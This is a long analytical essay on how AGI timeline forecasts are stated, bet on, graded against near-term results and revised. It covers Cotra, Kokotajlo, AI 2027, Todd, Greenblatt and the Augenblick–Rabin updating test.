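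Yudkowsky's best-known commitment is a bet with Caplan, who published the terms (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet, often described as even odds on doom by 2030, is also a 13-year loan. A borrower who could otherwise get money at a real interest rate of zero would need to think doom at least 50% likely to profit. At a 2% rate, the threshold falls to 35%, and at 5.5% it falls to zero, since $100 would grow to $200 anyway. Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real rates would stay below that level.

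Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet even harder to interpret. He had just lost two large bets, one on a Go match and one on the 2016 election, while Caplan kept winning his. He proposed the bet to "exploit" Caplan's luck on humanity's behalf, and said it did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". But he added that, even as a joke, surviving to 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

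In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky tweeted that AGI might take "surprisingly long" and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. A child conceived that month would start kindergarten around September 2028. One commenter in the 2025 thread read "a fair chance" as even odds and got a median of late 2028 for the end of humanity. Another reader also considered Yudkowsky's bets on the prediction site Manifold, where he had bet on human extinction by 2030 at up to 40%, and estimated a median of 2029 with a wide range. But "fair" could mean 30% or 70%, and the kindergarten remark and the bets concern extinction, which could come some time after AGI.

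Yudkowsky has been more precise about nearer events that outsiders can check. In his 2021 discussions with Paul Christiano about the pace of AI progress, he gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8%. So he objects less to numbers than to long-range dates. His phrase "well before 2050" would fit AGI in either 2030 or 2040, whereas Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a separate probability for each of those outcomes.

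### What an explicit number makes possible

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting Cotra's median of about 2050 steer its funding. He compared the foundation to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells the others there is a 10% chance of it going down within a week. Someone who knew the foundation's work replied on LessWrong that most of its AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, had not fully agreed with Cotra's report but called it a step forward because it let others challenge her reasoning.

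The history of Cotra's report supports Cotton-Barratt. Because she had published her inputs, John Crox could later trace most of her error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo says that soon after her spreadsheet appeared, he replaced the values he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. This may explain much of the large change in his estimate in 2020. Yudkowsky objected that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, the answer must come from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition plays a central part, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

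Yudkowsky is right that such a model doesn't guarantee that its output is correct. But unlike a bare intuition about the year, a published input can be compared with measurements years before AGI arrives. Cotra's precise definition also helps. Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Mechanize, argued in the same discussion that her 2050 estimate was still reasonable for the tenfold speedup in economic growth that her definition requires. He put his own median for that at about 2045.

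The reader who questioned the sharp drop after 2040 in Cotra's 2022 figures said his own median was somewhat earlier, but admitted that he lacked "something like the knowledge, courage, or epistemic virtue" to be as explicit. Because Cotra had published her probabilities, he was able to find a weak spot in them within days, but nobody could examine his forecast in the same way.

Planners also need more than a feeling that AGI is near. Yudkowsky answers that people should start preparing whatever the date, as they would if aliens were due to land in thirty years. That settles whether to start, but planners must still decide what to do first. Suppose a funder uses the probabilities of Ana, the invented forecaster whose median was 2032, to choose between a project that delivers results in 2027 and a training program that delivers them in 2035. Ana gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving after 2035,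 so the program has to be more than twice as valuable to be the better choice. The funder could not work that out from her median alone.

The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* urged readers to spend less time on timelines and more on calling their representatives. However, someone asking a legislator to act will probably have to say how soon the problem might arrive. One commenter agreed with the post that people plan too much around a single median year, but he wanted better probability distributions in its place.

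### Whether published medians herd opinion

The most serious drawback of publishing probabilities is that people copy each other. Lifland moved his median partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter ones, and Cotra described similar pressure from friends. If ten forecasters start from the same well-known estimate, their agreement is little more informative than one opinion.

But people also influence each other in private. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing anyone else's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Half of them fall in 2034 or 2035. The method prevented copying during the exercise, but it couldn't remove the influence of years of shared conversations. Ord gave these figures eight years later in a reply to Yudkowsky,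 so until then outsiders couldn't use them or give them less weight because they came from one institute.

Some people deliberately kept their short timelines private. A commenter in the 2025 thread recalled a confidential talk in 2018 whose hosts feared that openness would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This is a real reason for silence, although the colleagues at the talk could still influence each other.

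The smoke experiment Yudkowsky cites also supports publishing. The students stayed in their seats because each could see only the others' calm faces, and admitting their fear would have ended the false calm. A late date from a respected funder can reassure people in the same way, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about 2050, but the remedy is for others to publish earlier dates beside it. Forecasters can reduce copying by writing down their own estimates before reading anyone else's, and by listing their reasons so that readers can see which ones overlap. Publishing a framework does not force people to agree, since FutureSearch used the AI 2027 group's framework and reached a much later date.

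### What each form reveals after a miss

Forecasters can commit to a view in several ways that fall between silence and a full probability distribution. Suppose Ana uses each of them, and AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2040.

| What Ana published | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|
| Only that she was worried | Nothing about her forecast |
| "AGI by 2032" | She was wrong, but she may have been 55% sure or 99% sure |
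| An even-money bet on AGI by 2032 | She lost a bet she thought she had at least a 50% chance of winning |
| "AGI by 2032 unless governments slow it down" | Nothing, if they did |
| Her full table of probabilities | She gave this outcome a 25% chance |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has kept the most disciplined record of dated predictions without probabilities. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he took to mean not before 2050. He grades the list every New Year's Day and intends to continue until 2050. The list gives no date for AGI itself, but he expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

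When an event happens before one of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, readers can see that he was too pessimistic, and by how many years. He gives no confidence levels, but he has made dozens of predictions, so readers can count how often he is right. That count is an imperfect measure of his accuracy, because easy predictions raise it and he does the grading himself. For example, he forecast that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counted the generative AI boom of 2023 as a success, although those systems are built with deep learning.

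Other skeptics have written shorter lists. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a programmer predicted that AI would not outperform most AI researchers or coders by then, and that nobody would be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027. Readers will be able to check both soon. But in the comments, a member of the AI 2027 team replied that the team also expected AGI after 2027, and asked by what year the programmer thought AGI was 50% likely. Even if every prediction on the list comes true, readers won't know whether the programmer expected AGI in 2029 or 2060.

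A bet usually has precise terms and adds a financial penalty for being wrong. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a new bet with Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because the term is under four years, interest matters much less than in Yudkowsky's bet. Over a full four years, Colbourn would expect to profit if he thought doom was at least 46% likely, assuming a 2% real interest rate, or at least 38% likely at 5.5%. He had already bet €10,000 on a similar question, and in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* he said he had offered to bet up to $250,000, partly to show he was serious.

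Even so, an outsider will learn little when such a bet is settled. If Yudkowsky really gave doom by 2030 a 35% chance in 2017, he gave survival 65%, while Caplan gave it almost 100%, so surviving to 2030 would favor Caplan's view by only about 1.5 to 1. Nobody will collect if the pessimist is right. The size of the stake also depends on the bettor's wealth, taste for publicity and willingness to repay. *Betting on AI risk*, a post by Strange Loop Canon, lists buying Nvidia shares as another common answer to the demand that pessimists put money behind their views. But those shares would gain from an AI boom whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2050.

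Bets work better when both sides will live to see the outcome. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan stakes $5,000 against Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. One way Karnofsky can win is if world output reaches at least four times a reference level by the end of 2044. Under the terms, Caplan judges who has won, and the bet may take 18 years to settle.

A commenter under Caplan's post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in a 2008 bet, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world survives. Those terms make sense for Yudkowsky only if he thinks that outcome has about a 1% chance or less. The bet has no deadline, so a delay of fifty years would not count against him. This is consistent with his general position, which is that he is nearly certain what such an AI would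 do but commits to very little about when it will exist.

Conditional forecasts are useful for planning, but a forecaster can avoid being proved wrong if the condition fails. The AI Futures Project's dates of late 2026 assume no deliberate slowdown, and several companies have already paused some work. The group can keep its forecast testable by also publishing the probability that there will be no slowdown. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 without a slowdown, a 20% chance with one, and a 60% chance that there will be none, the overall probability is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. Readers can then score the overall forecast whatever governments and companies do, and the slowdown estimate separately.

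## Scoring the forecasters on their near-term predictions

Almost none of the AGI dates published since 2020 have passed, so nobody can score them yet. Many of the same forecasters also predicted benchmark results, company revenue or AI capabilities a few years ahead, and readers can already check many of these predictions. The results show whether a forecaster reads the current trend correctly and whether they usually expect things too early or too late. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still misjudge how far along it AGI lies.

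### Kokotajlo's story of 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected training runs to cost over $100 million by 2023 and AI revenue to cover that cost the same year, and both happened. For 2025, he had expected companies to focus less on making models bigger than on letting them work longer before answering, in groups that check one another's work. This fairly describes today's reasoning models and agents. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to be using chatbots by 2026, with no visible effect on economic growth. He now estimates that billions use them.

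He predicted some developments too late and others too early. He expected US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI success at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten points out that both came in late 2022. He expected new chip factories too soon, and he thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, when it got worse. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would drive political camps onto separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the effect is hard to measure.

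Kokotajlo said he had just asked what the obvious next step would be for the technology of the time, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was over- or underconfident. Selection bias also makes the essay look better, since few people go back to grade a five-year-old forecast that turned out wrong.

Collier asked how far this record should raise her trust in AI 2027. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 story moves from text prediction to chatbots, then reasoning, then agents. AI 2027 involves more steps in less time, including AI that learns continuously, new model designs and an intelligence explosion. The 2021 story also ends in 2026, while his median for AGI when he wrote it was 2029.

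### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means the same speed, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in AI 2027 a leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by this simple calculation events moved about a third as fast as in the scenario.

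The other results were mixed. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of AI 2027's own forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

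The overall grade depends on how one averages. Of the group's 15 predictions that could be graded numerically, seven were about computing power. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, which the group reported as about 65%. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because it cares more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies have. An outside check in the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had put reality about one month behind the scenario after roughly six months, a pace of about 83%.

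In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70–90%. By then revenue was well ahead of the scenario. The first grade had been pulled down by AI's boost to research, which scored just 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this score was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, not because the boost was growing slowly.

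That category now looks like one of the scenario's best. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up research on AI software 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's assessment put Anthropic's overall progress at about twice its earlier pace in October, with most of the gain due to AI. These are different quantities, but a prediction that scored worst in early 2026 had roughly come true by autumn. The time-horizon forecast has instead become less accurate. The 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, as with earlier models, it is about ten hours. That is three and a half doublings short of the forecast, or about a year at the latest rate.

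The group used its grade to adjust its dates. The explosive part of the scenario starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months become 32 and the start moves to the end of 2027. At 70% it moves to October 2027, and at 90% only to March. This method stretches the whole scenario by one factor, but 2025 and most of 2026 were the slow part, when AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development. A grade for those years can't show whether the fast part would run at the same fraction of its predicted speed. The group expected that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be confident either way about an explosion starting in 2027.

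### One year ahead

The largest scoring of near-term forecasts comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the site asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

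| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
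| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges for the five benchmarks contained it between 70% and 87% of the time, which is close to the intended 80%. The revenue ranges contained it only 58% of the time, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

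Ajeya Cotra came third. In a review of her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had predicted somewhat too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had predicted far too little revenue, at $17 billion, partly because the survey gave 2024 revenue as about $4.5 billion. A friend of hers estimated $6.4 billion. Her forecast was about 3.8 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, removing about half of the error.

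In January 2026 Cotra registered new predictions. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. In March she abandoned that forecast and raised her guess to over 100 hours, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. In November METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours on a new set of tasks. Her January median was therefore too low, but her revised guess may be too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the latest rate.

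She had also described ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one, which implies about five successes. She scored the tasks as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two, beating a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play and solving every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had probably managed two more, a simple visual novel and, at least in spirit, a publishable mathematics paper. Organizing a 100-guest wedding was still far off, and she was unsure about a child's birthday party.

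Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Four of the ten had arrived with four and a half months to go, which fits her conclusion but is also close to the five her odds implied. She decided not to raise her 10% chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 by any fixed rule. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and several people she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were too fast.

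### Four years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress.

| AI result | Chance the experts gave it | Chance the superforecasters gave it |
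|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, which is evidence that people don't always underestimate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

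Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers did about one standard deviation better than the typical individual. It slightly outperformed the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

Differences in how far ahead people were forecasting explain part of the contrast with the survey of 421 people. Suppose a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but they double every four. After one year the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4, and after four years by a factor of 35. The people who answered the AI Digest survey also followed AI closely, and most of them already expected rapid progress.

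### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared several groups and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company heads had slightly overestimated it. Todd drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute had to revise its first report after the critic titotal and others objected to how it had presented a question about the panel's own future verdict.

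Most people in Todd's comparison expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the two had $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress on benchmarks. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

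The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI said it had solved one in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated the proof, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

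He attributed his forecasts of slow progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between it and the old trend. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, which on an exponential trend is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes. He was assessing his own forecasts, but he published the numbers, and the errors he admits are larger than the ones he excuses.

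Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

### Company heads and Anthropic's "early 2027"

Todd suggests that what company heads predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks much harsher. By 4 September it had settled five of 11 prominent forecasts, with one hit and four misses. The misses all predicted events too early. They were Hinton's forecast on radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

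The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. The site records only hits and misses, so it treats a prediction that comes true a year late like one that never comes true. It also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be predictions of fast progress. Finally, it ignores probabilities. Its only hit credits Yudkowsky with predicting a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he had given that only a 16% chance, against Christiano's 8%, so the medal was just two-to-one evidence in favor of his forecast.

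Anthropic has made the boldest prediction that can soon be checked. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a Redwood Research post from about November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen before then. He compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027. He thought this outcome was about 6% likely.

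His steps give a speed-up for research engineers and the length of the company's own engineering tasks that AI usually completes. He estimated that AI's horizon on these tasks is half the horizon METR measures, so doubling his task lengths makes them comparable to METR's figures. In the comparison below, "many months" means at least three months, or 500 working hours.

| Step | Engineers' speed-up | Length of task AI usually completes | METR horizon required | METR's reading |
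|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day | 16 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks | 160 hours | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months | 1,000 hours or more | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

AI was close to the schedule in March, but by September it was behind by a factor of at least 25, or at least 17 months of progress at the latest rate. Anthropic looks much better in the speed-up column. Its staff reported a fourfold coding speed-up in April and a twelvefold productivity gain in the autumn polls, but METR considers such surveys weak evidence.

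Greenblatt's own predictions were too slow. For early 2027, he had predicted AI that could usually complete a full day of an engineer's work, which by his conversion requires a METR horizon of 16 hours. Mythos Preview had reached that horizon by May. He also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi reports, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. Part of that acceleration has other causes, but if AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone speeds up progress by roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times, which is still clearly above his range.

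Greenblatt proposed to call Anthropic's claim false if AI obviously can't automate AI research, or most other remote work, by the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%, compared with his own 6%. If the claim fails, the result will favor him by 94 to 50, or about two to one. If it comes true, the result will favor Anthropic by 50 to 6, or about eight to one.

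### Who was too slow and who was too fast

| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Famous open mathematics problem solved around 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | Too slow by 28 years, if the proof holds |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath at 97% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 | Too slow by over 3 years |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow by 8 months |
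| AI Digest survey | $16 billion in revenue, end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow by a factor of 1.9 |
| Cotra, December 2024 | $17 billion, same question | about $30.5 billion | Too slow by a factor of 1.8 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | Too slow by a factor of 1.7 |
| Greenblatt | AI speeds up progress 1.15–1.3 times in 2026 | about 1.7–1.8 times at Anthropic | Too slow; the true gain was at least twice as large |
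| AI 2027, events of 2025 | Pace of 1 | about 0.65 | Too fast by about half |
| AI 2027, largest company's revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion | Too slow by a factor of 1.7 |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not by then | Too fast |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Not by then | Too fast |

AI 2027 is the only forecast here with large errors in both directions. It overestimated what AI would do in 2025 and underestimated how much customers would pay for it in 2026, but it was still more accurate overall than most of the cautious forecasts.

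### From near-term accuracy to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, accuracy on the benchmark questions had no clear relationship to AGI timelines. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected this later had +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.39). Because 90% of respondents expected these machines by 2040, the comparison provides little evidence about people with much later dates. In its own tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risks.

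According to Epoch AI, two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. It gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as examples. If both give a benchmark result an 80% chance and it happens, the result doesn't favor one man's AGI date over the other's. Only predictions on which they differ can help show whose forecast is better, and there are few of those so far. Erdil's predictions about video games and laundry-folding robots won't help if Lifland expects the same things.

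When forecasters disagree, one run of fast progress can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI around 2030 gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance, and another who expects it around 2050 gives each 40%. If the milestones are independent and all ten are reached, the odds favor the early forecaster by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. If all ten depend on whether a single trend continues, either all are reached or none are, and the odds are only 2 to 1. The milestones of 2025 and 2026 seem much closer to the second case. Todd attributes his slow forecasts largely to one question, whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, and the same few models then set the records on FrontierMath, programming tests and time horizons.

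The tournament results are another reason for caution in judging AGI timelines by near-term accuracy. A rule that extends the current trend did at least as well as the median of 169 people, but it can't predict when AI will be able to replace a researcher. In 2025, Lifland estimated that getting from the best human scores on RE-Bench to a superhuman coder would take about three and a half years without any help from AI. The 421 forecasters predicted the 2025 RE-Bench score almost exactly, but no RE-Bench score can show whether the remaining gap is one year or ten. Greenblatt also expected a gap in 2025, of perhaps a few years, between saturating the easier benchmarks and fully automating engineering.

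Many of the scores also come from the forecasters themselves. These scores aren't always flattering, as Todd and Cotra show, but the forecasters control which predictions count and how to average them. For AI 2027, the choice of average moved the grade from 65% to 84%. Self-scorers can also pick easy questions. *Predictions*, the annual State of AI Report's record of its own forecasts, lists a score of 57% on 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with half credit for partial hits. Its writers say they avoid predicting that nothing unusual will happen, because such predictions would score well and be worthless. Brooks also grades himself and has the same freedom, though he fixed his list in 2018.

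A near-term miss is most informative about an AGI forecast when both predictions depend on the same quantity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt put the chance that AI could largely automate AI research at about 25% within four years and about 50% within eight. He later argued that AI could speed up engineering a good deal without greatly changing the overall pace of progress, and that the pace would change greatly only at a higher level of capability, further away. If METR is right about Anthropic, the pace has already changed greatly, which counts against the reasoning behind his odds as well as his forecast for 2026. An error of the same size on FrontierMath would have been much weaker evidence about when he should expect AGI.

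## Which ways of revising followed the evidence

Scores on near-term forecasts show who read the trends correctly, but not whether a forecaster had good reasons for moving an AGI date. A reader can judge those reasons without waiting for AGI by asking four questions about each series of estimates. Did the milestone stay the same? Did a dated piece of evidence prompt each change? How long after the evidence did the change follow? Did the changes keep going in one direction, so that an observer could have predicted the next one?

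### Six patterns

| Pattern | Main cases | Same milestone? | Dated evidence? | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shortening | Cotra, Erdil | Mostly; Cotra lowered her bar in 2022 | Some; Cotra's 2022 reasons were mostly rethinking | Unclear | Always earlier |
| Shortening, lengthening, shortening | Kokotajlo, Lifland | Loosely at first, by named milestones since 2025 | Usually, since 2025 | Five days to nine weeks in 2026 | Both ways |
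| Fixed date | Kurzweil, Legg | Roughly; Legg now says "minimal AGI" | Not for keeping the date | Not measurable | None until Legg's move in November 2026 |
| Rolling range | Hinton since April 2025, Hassabis until January 2026 | Roughly | Rarely | Not measurable | Later by a month every month |
| Change of definition | Altman | No | No | Not measurable | Unclear |
| No date | Yudkowsky | No dated milestone | No | Not measurable | None |

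Chollet and Patel each made one large revision, and neither fits any of these rows. Chollet does best on the questions about milestone and evidence. He announced his new estimate eight months after the o3 result that prompted it.

Lags are hard to measure because their length depends on the starting point, as Patel's case shows. In June 2025, about 16 months before he changed his estimate, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt gave him the argument he later accepted. Counted from the results in mathematics that persuaded him, the lag was a few months at most.

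Kokotajlo and Lifland have the shortest documented lags between new evidence and a revised estimate. METR released its larger task set on 29 January 2026, and they used it in their update of 2 April. In November they published five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, prefers to count from Anthropic's own estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card, which makes the November lag nearly seven weeks, though METR also had scores from unreleased models.

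### How far a probability should move

Direction is the hardest of the four to judge by eye. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that needs only the forecaster's probabilities, with no knowledge of the news behind them. They take the probability p of one fixed event and measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a consistent forecaster,

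expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p).

The rule follows because today's probability, p, must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster may hold tomorrow. If q is tomorrow's probability, then E[q] = p. Expected movement is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (E[q] − E[q²]), which also equals E[q²] − p².

Ben, the invented forecaster at 50% who was waiting for a test result, follows the rule. He has a 40% chance of rising 30 points and a 60% chance of falling 20, so his expected movement is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. His uncertainty falls from 0.25 to either 0.16 or 0.21, with a probability-weighted average of 0.19, so the expected fall is also 0.06.

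Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her movement, the square of that change, was 0.04, so her uncertainty, p(1 − p), should have fallen by 0.04 on average. Instead it rose by 0.10, from 0.1275 to 0.2275.

That doesn't prove she made a mistake, because the rule holds only on average. Suppose that in 2020 she expected a 20% chance of evidence that would raise her estimate to 35%, and an 80% chance of evidence that would lower it to 10%. The weighted average is her original 15%, so she would have been consistent even though the less likely case happened.

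One forecaster's estimates have to move a great deal before they are strong evidence of inconsistent updating. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, which measures movement as the sum of squared changes, a consistent forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 1.95. Cotra would have had to go from 15% to 35% and back about 24 times to reach that total.

Too little movement doesn't prove that a forecaster made an error either. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If his chance of lasting ten weeks without one is 50%, an observer's estimate rises with each week that passes without a gaffe, from 50% to 54%, then 57%, and so on to 100%. The total movement over these ten upward changes is about 0.026, a tenth of the average. Yet the observer made no error, and half of all such campaigns would look like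 this.

The test also can't assess a first move away from 50%. Any such move passes, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are always equal. Legg's rise from 50% to 65%, for example, gives 0.0225 for both, assuming the two figures describe the same event. This matters for AGI forecasts because a median is by definition a 50% forecast, so the test can't assess the first revision of one.

The test also can't be applied to a list of dates without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. For an expected date, the starting variance replaces p(1 − p) as the allowance for the sum of squared revisions. A standard deviation of ten years gives a variance of 100, enough for ten revisions of about three years each. With a standard deviation of three years, a single three-year revision would use up the allowance. Most of the dates published since 2020 came without a figure for the forecaster's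 uncertainty.

### What a pooled test would need

Pooling many series avoids relying on a single lucky or unlucky case, but only a few forecasters have published two probabilities for the same fixed year. The record kept by the AI Futures Project adds two such pairs to Cotra's.

| Forecaster | Event | Change in probability | Movement | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2020 | Human-machine parity by 2040 | 30% to 40% | 0.01 | up 0.03 |
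| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 0.04 | up 0.10 |
| Lifland, 2021 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | just over 10% to about 20% | 0.01 | up 0.07 |

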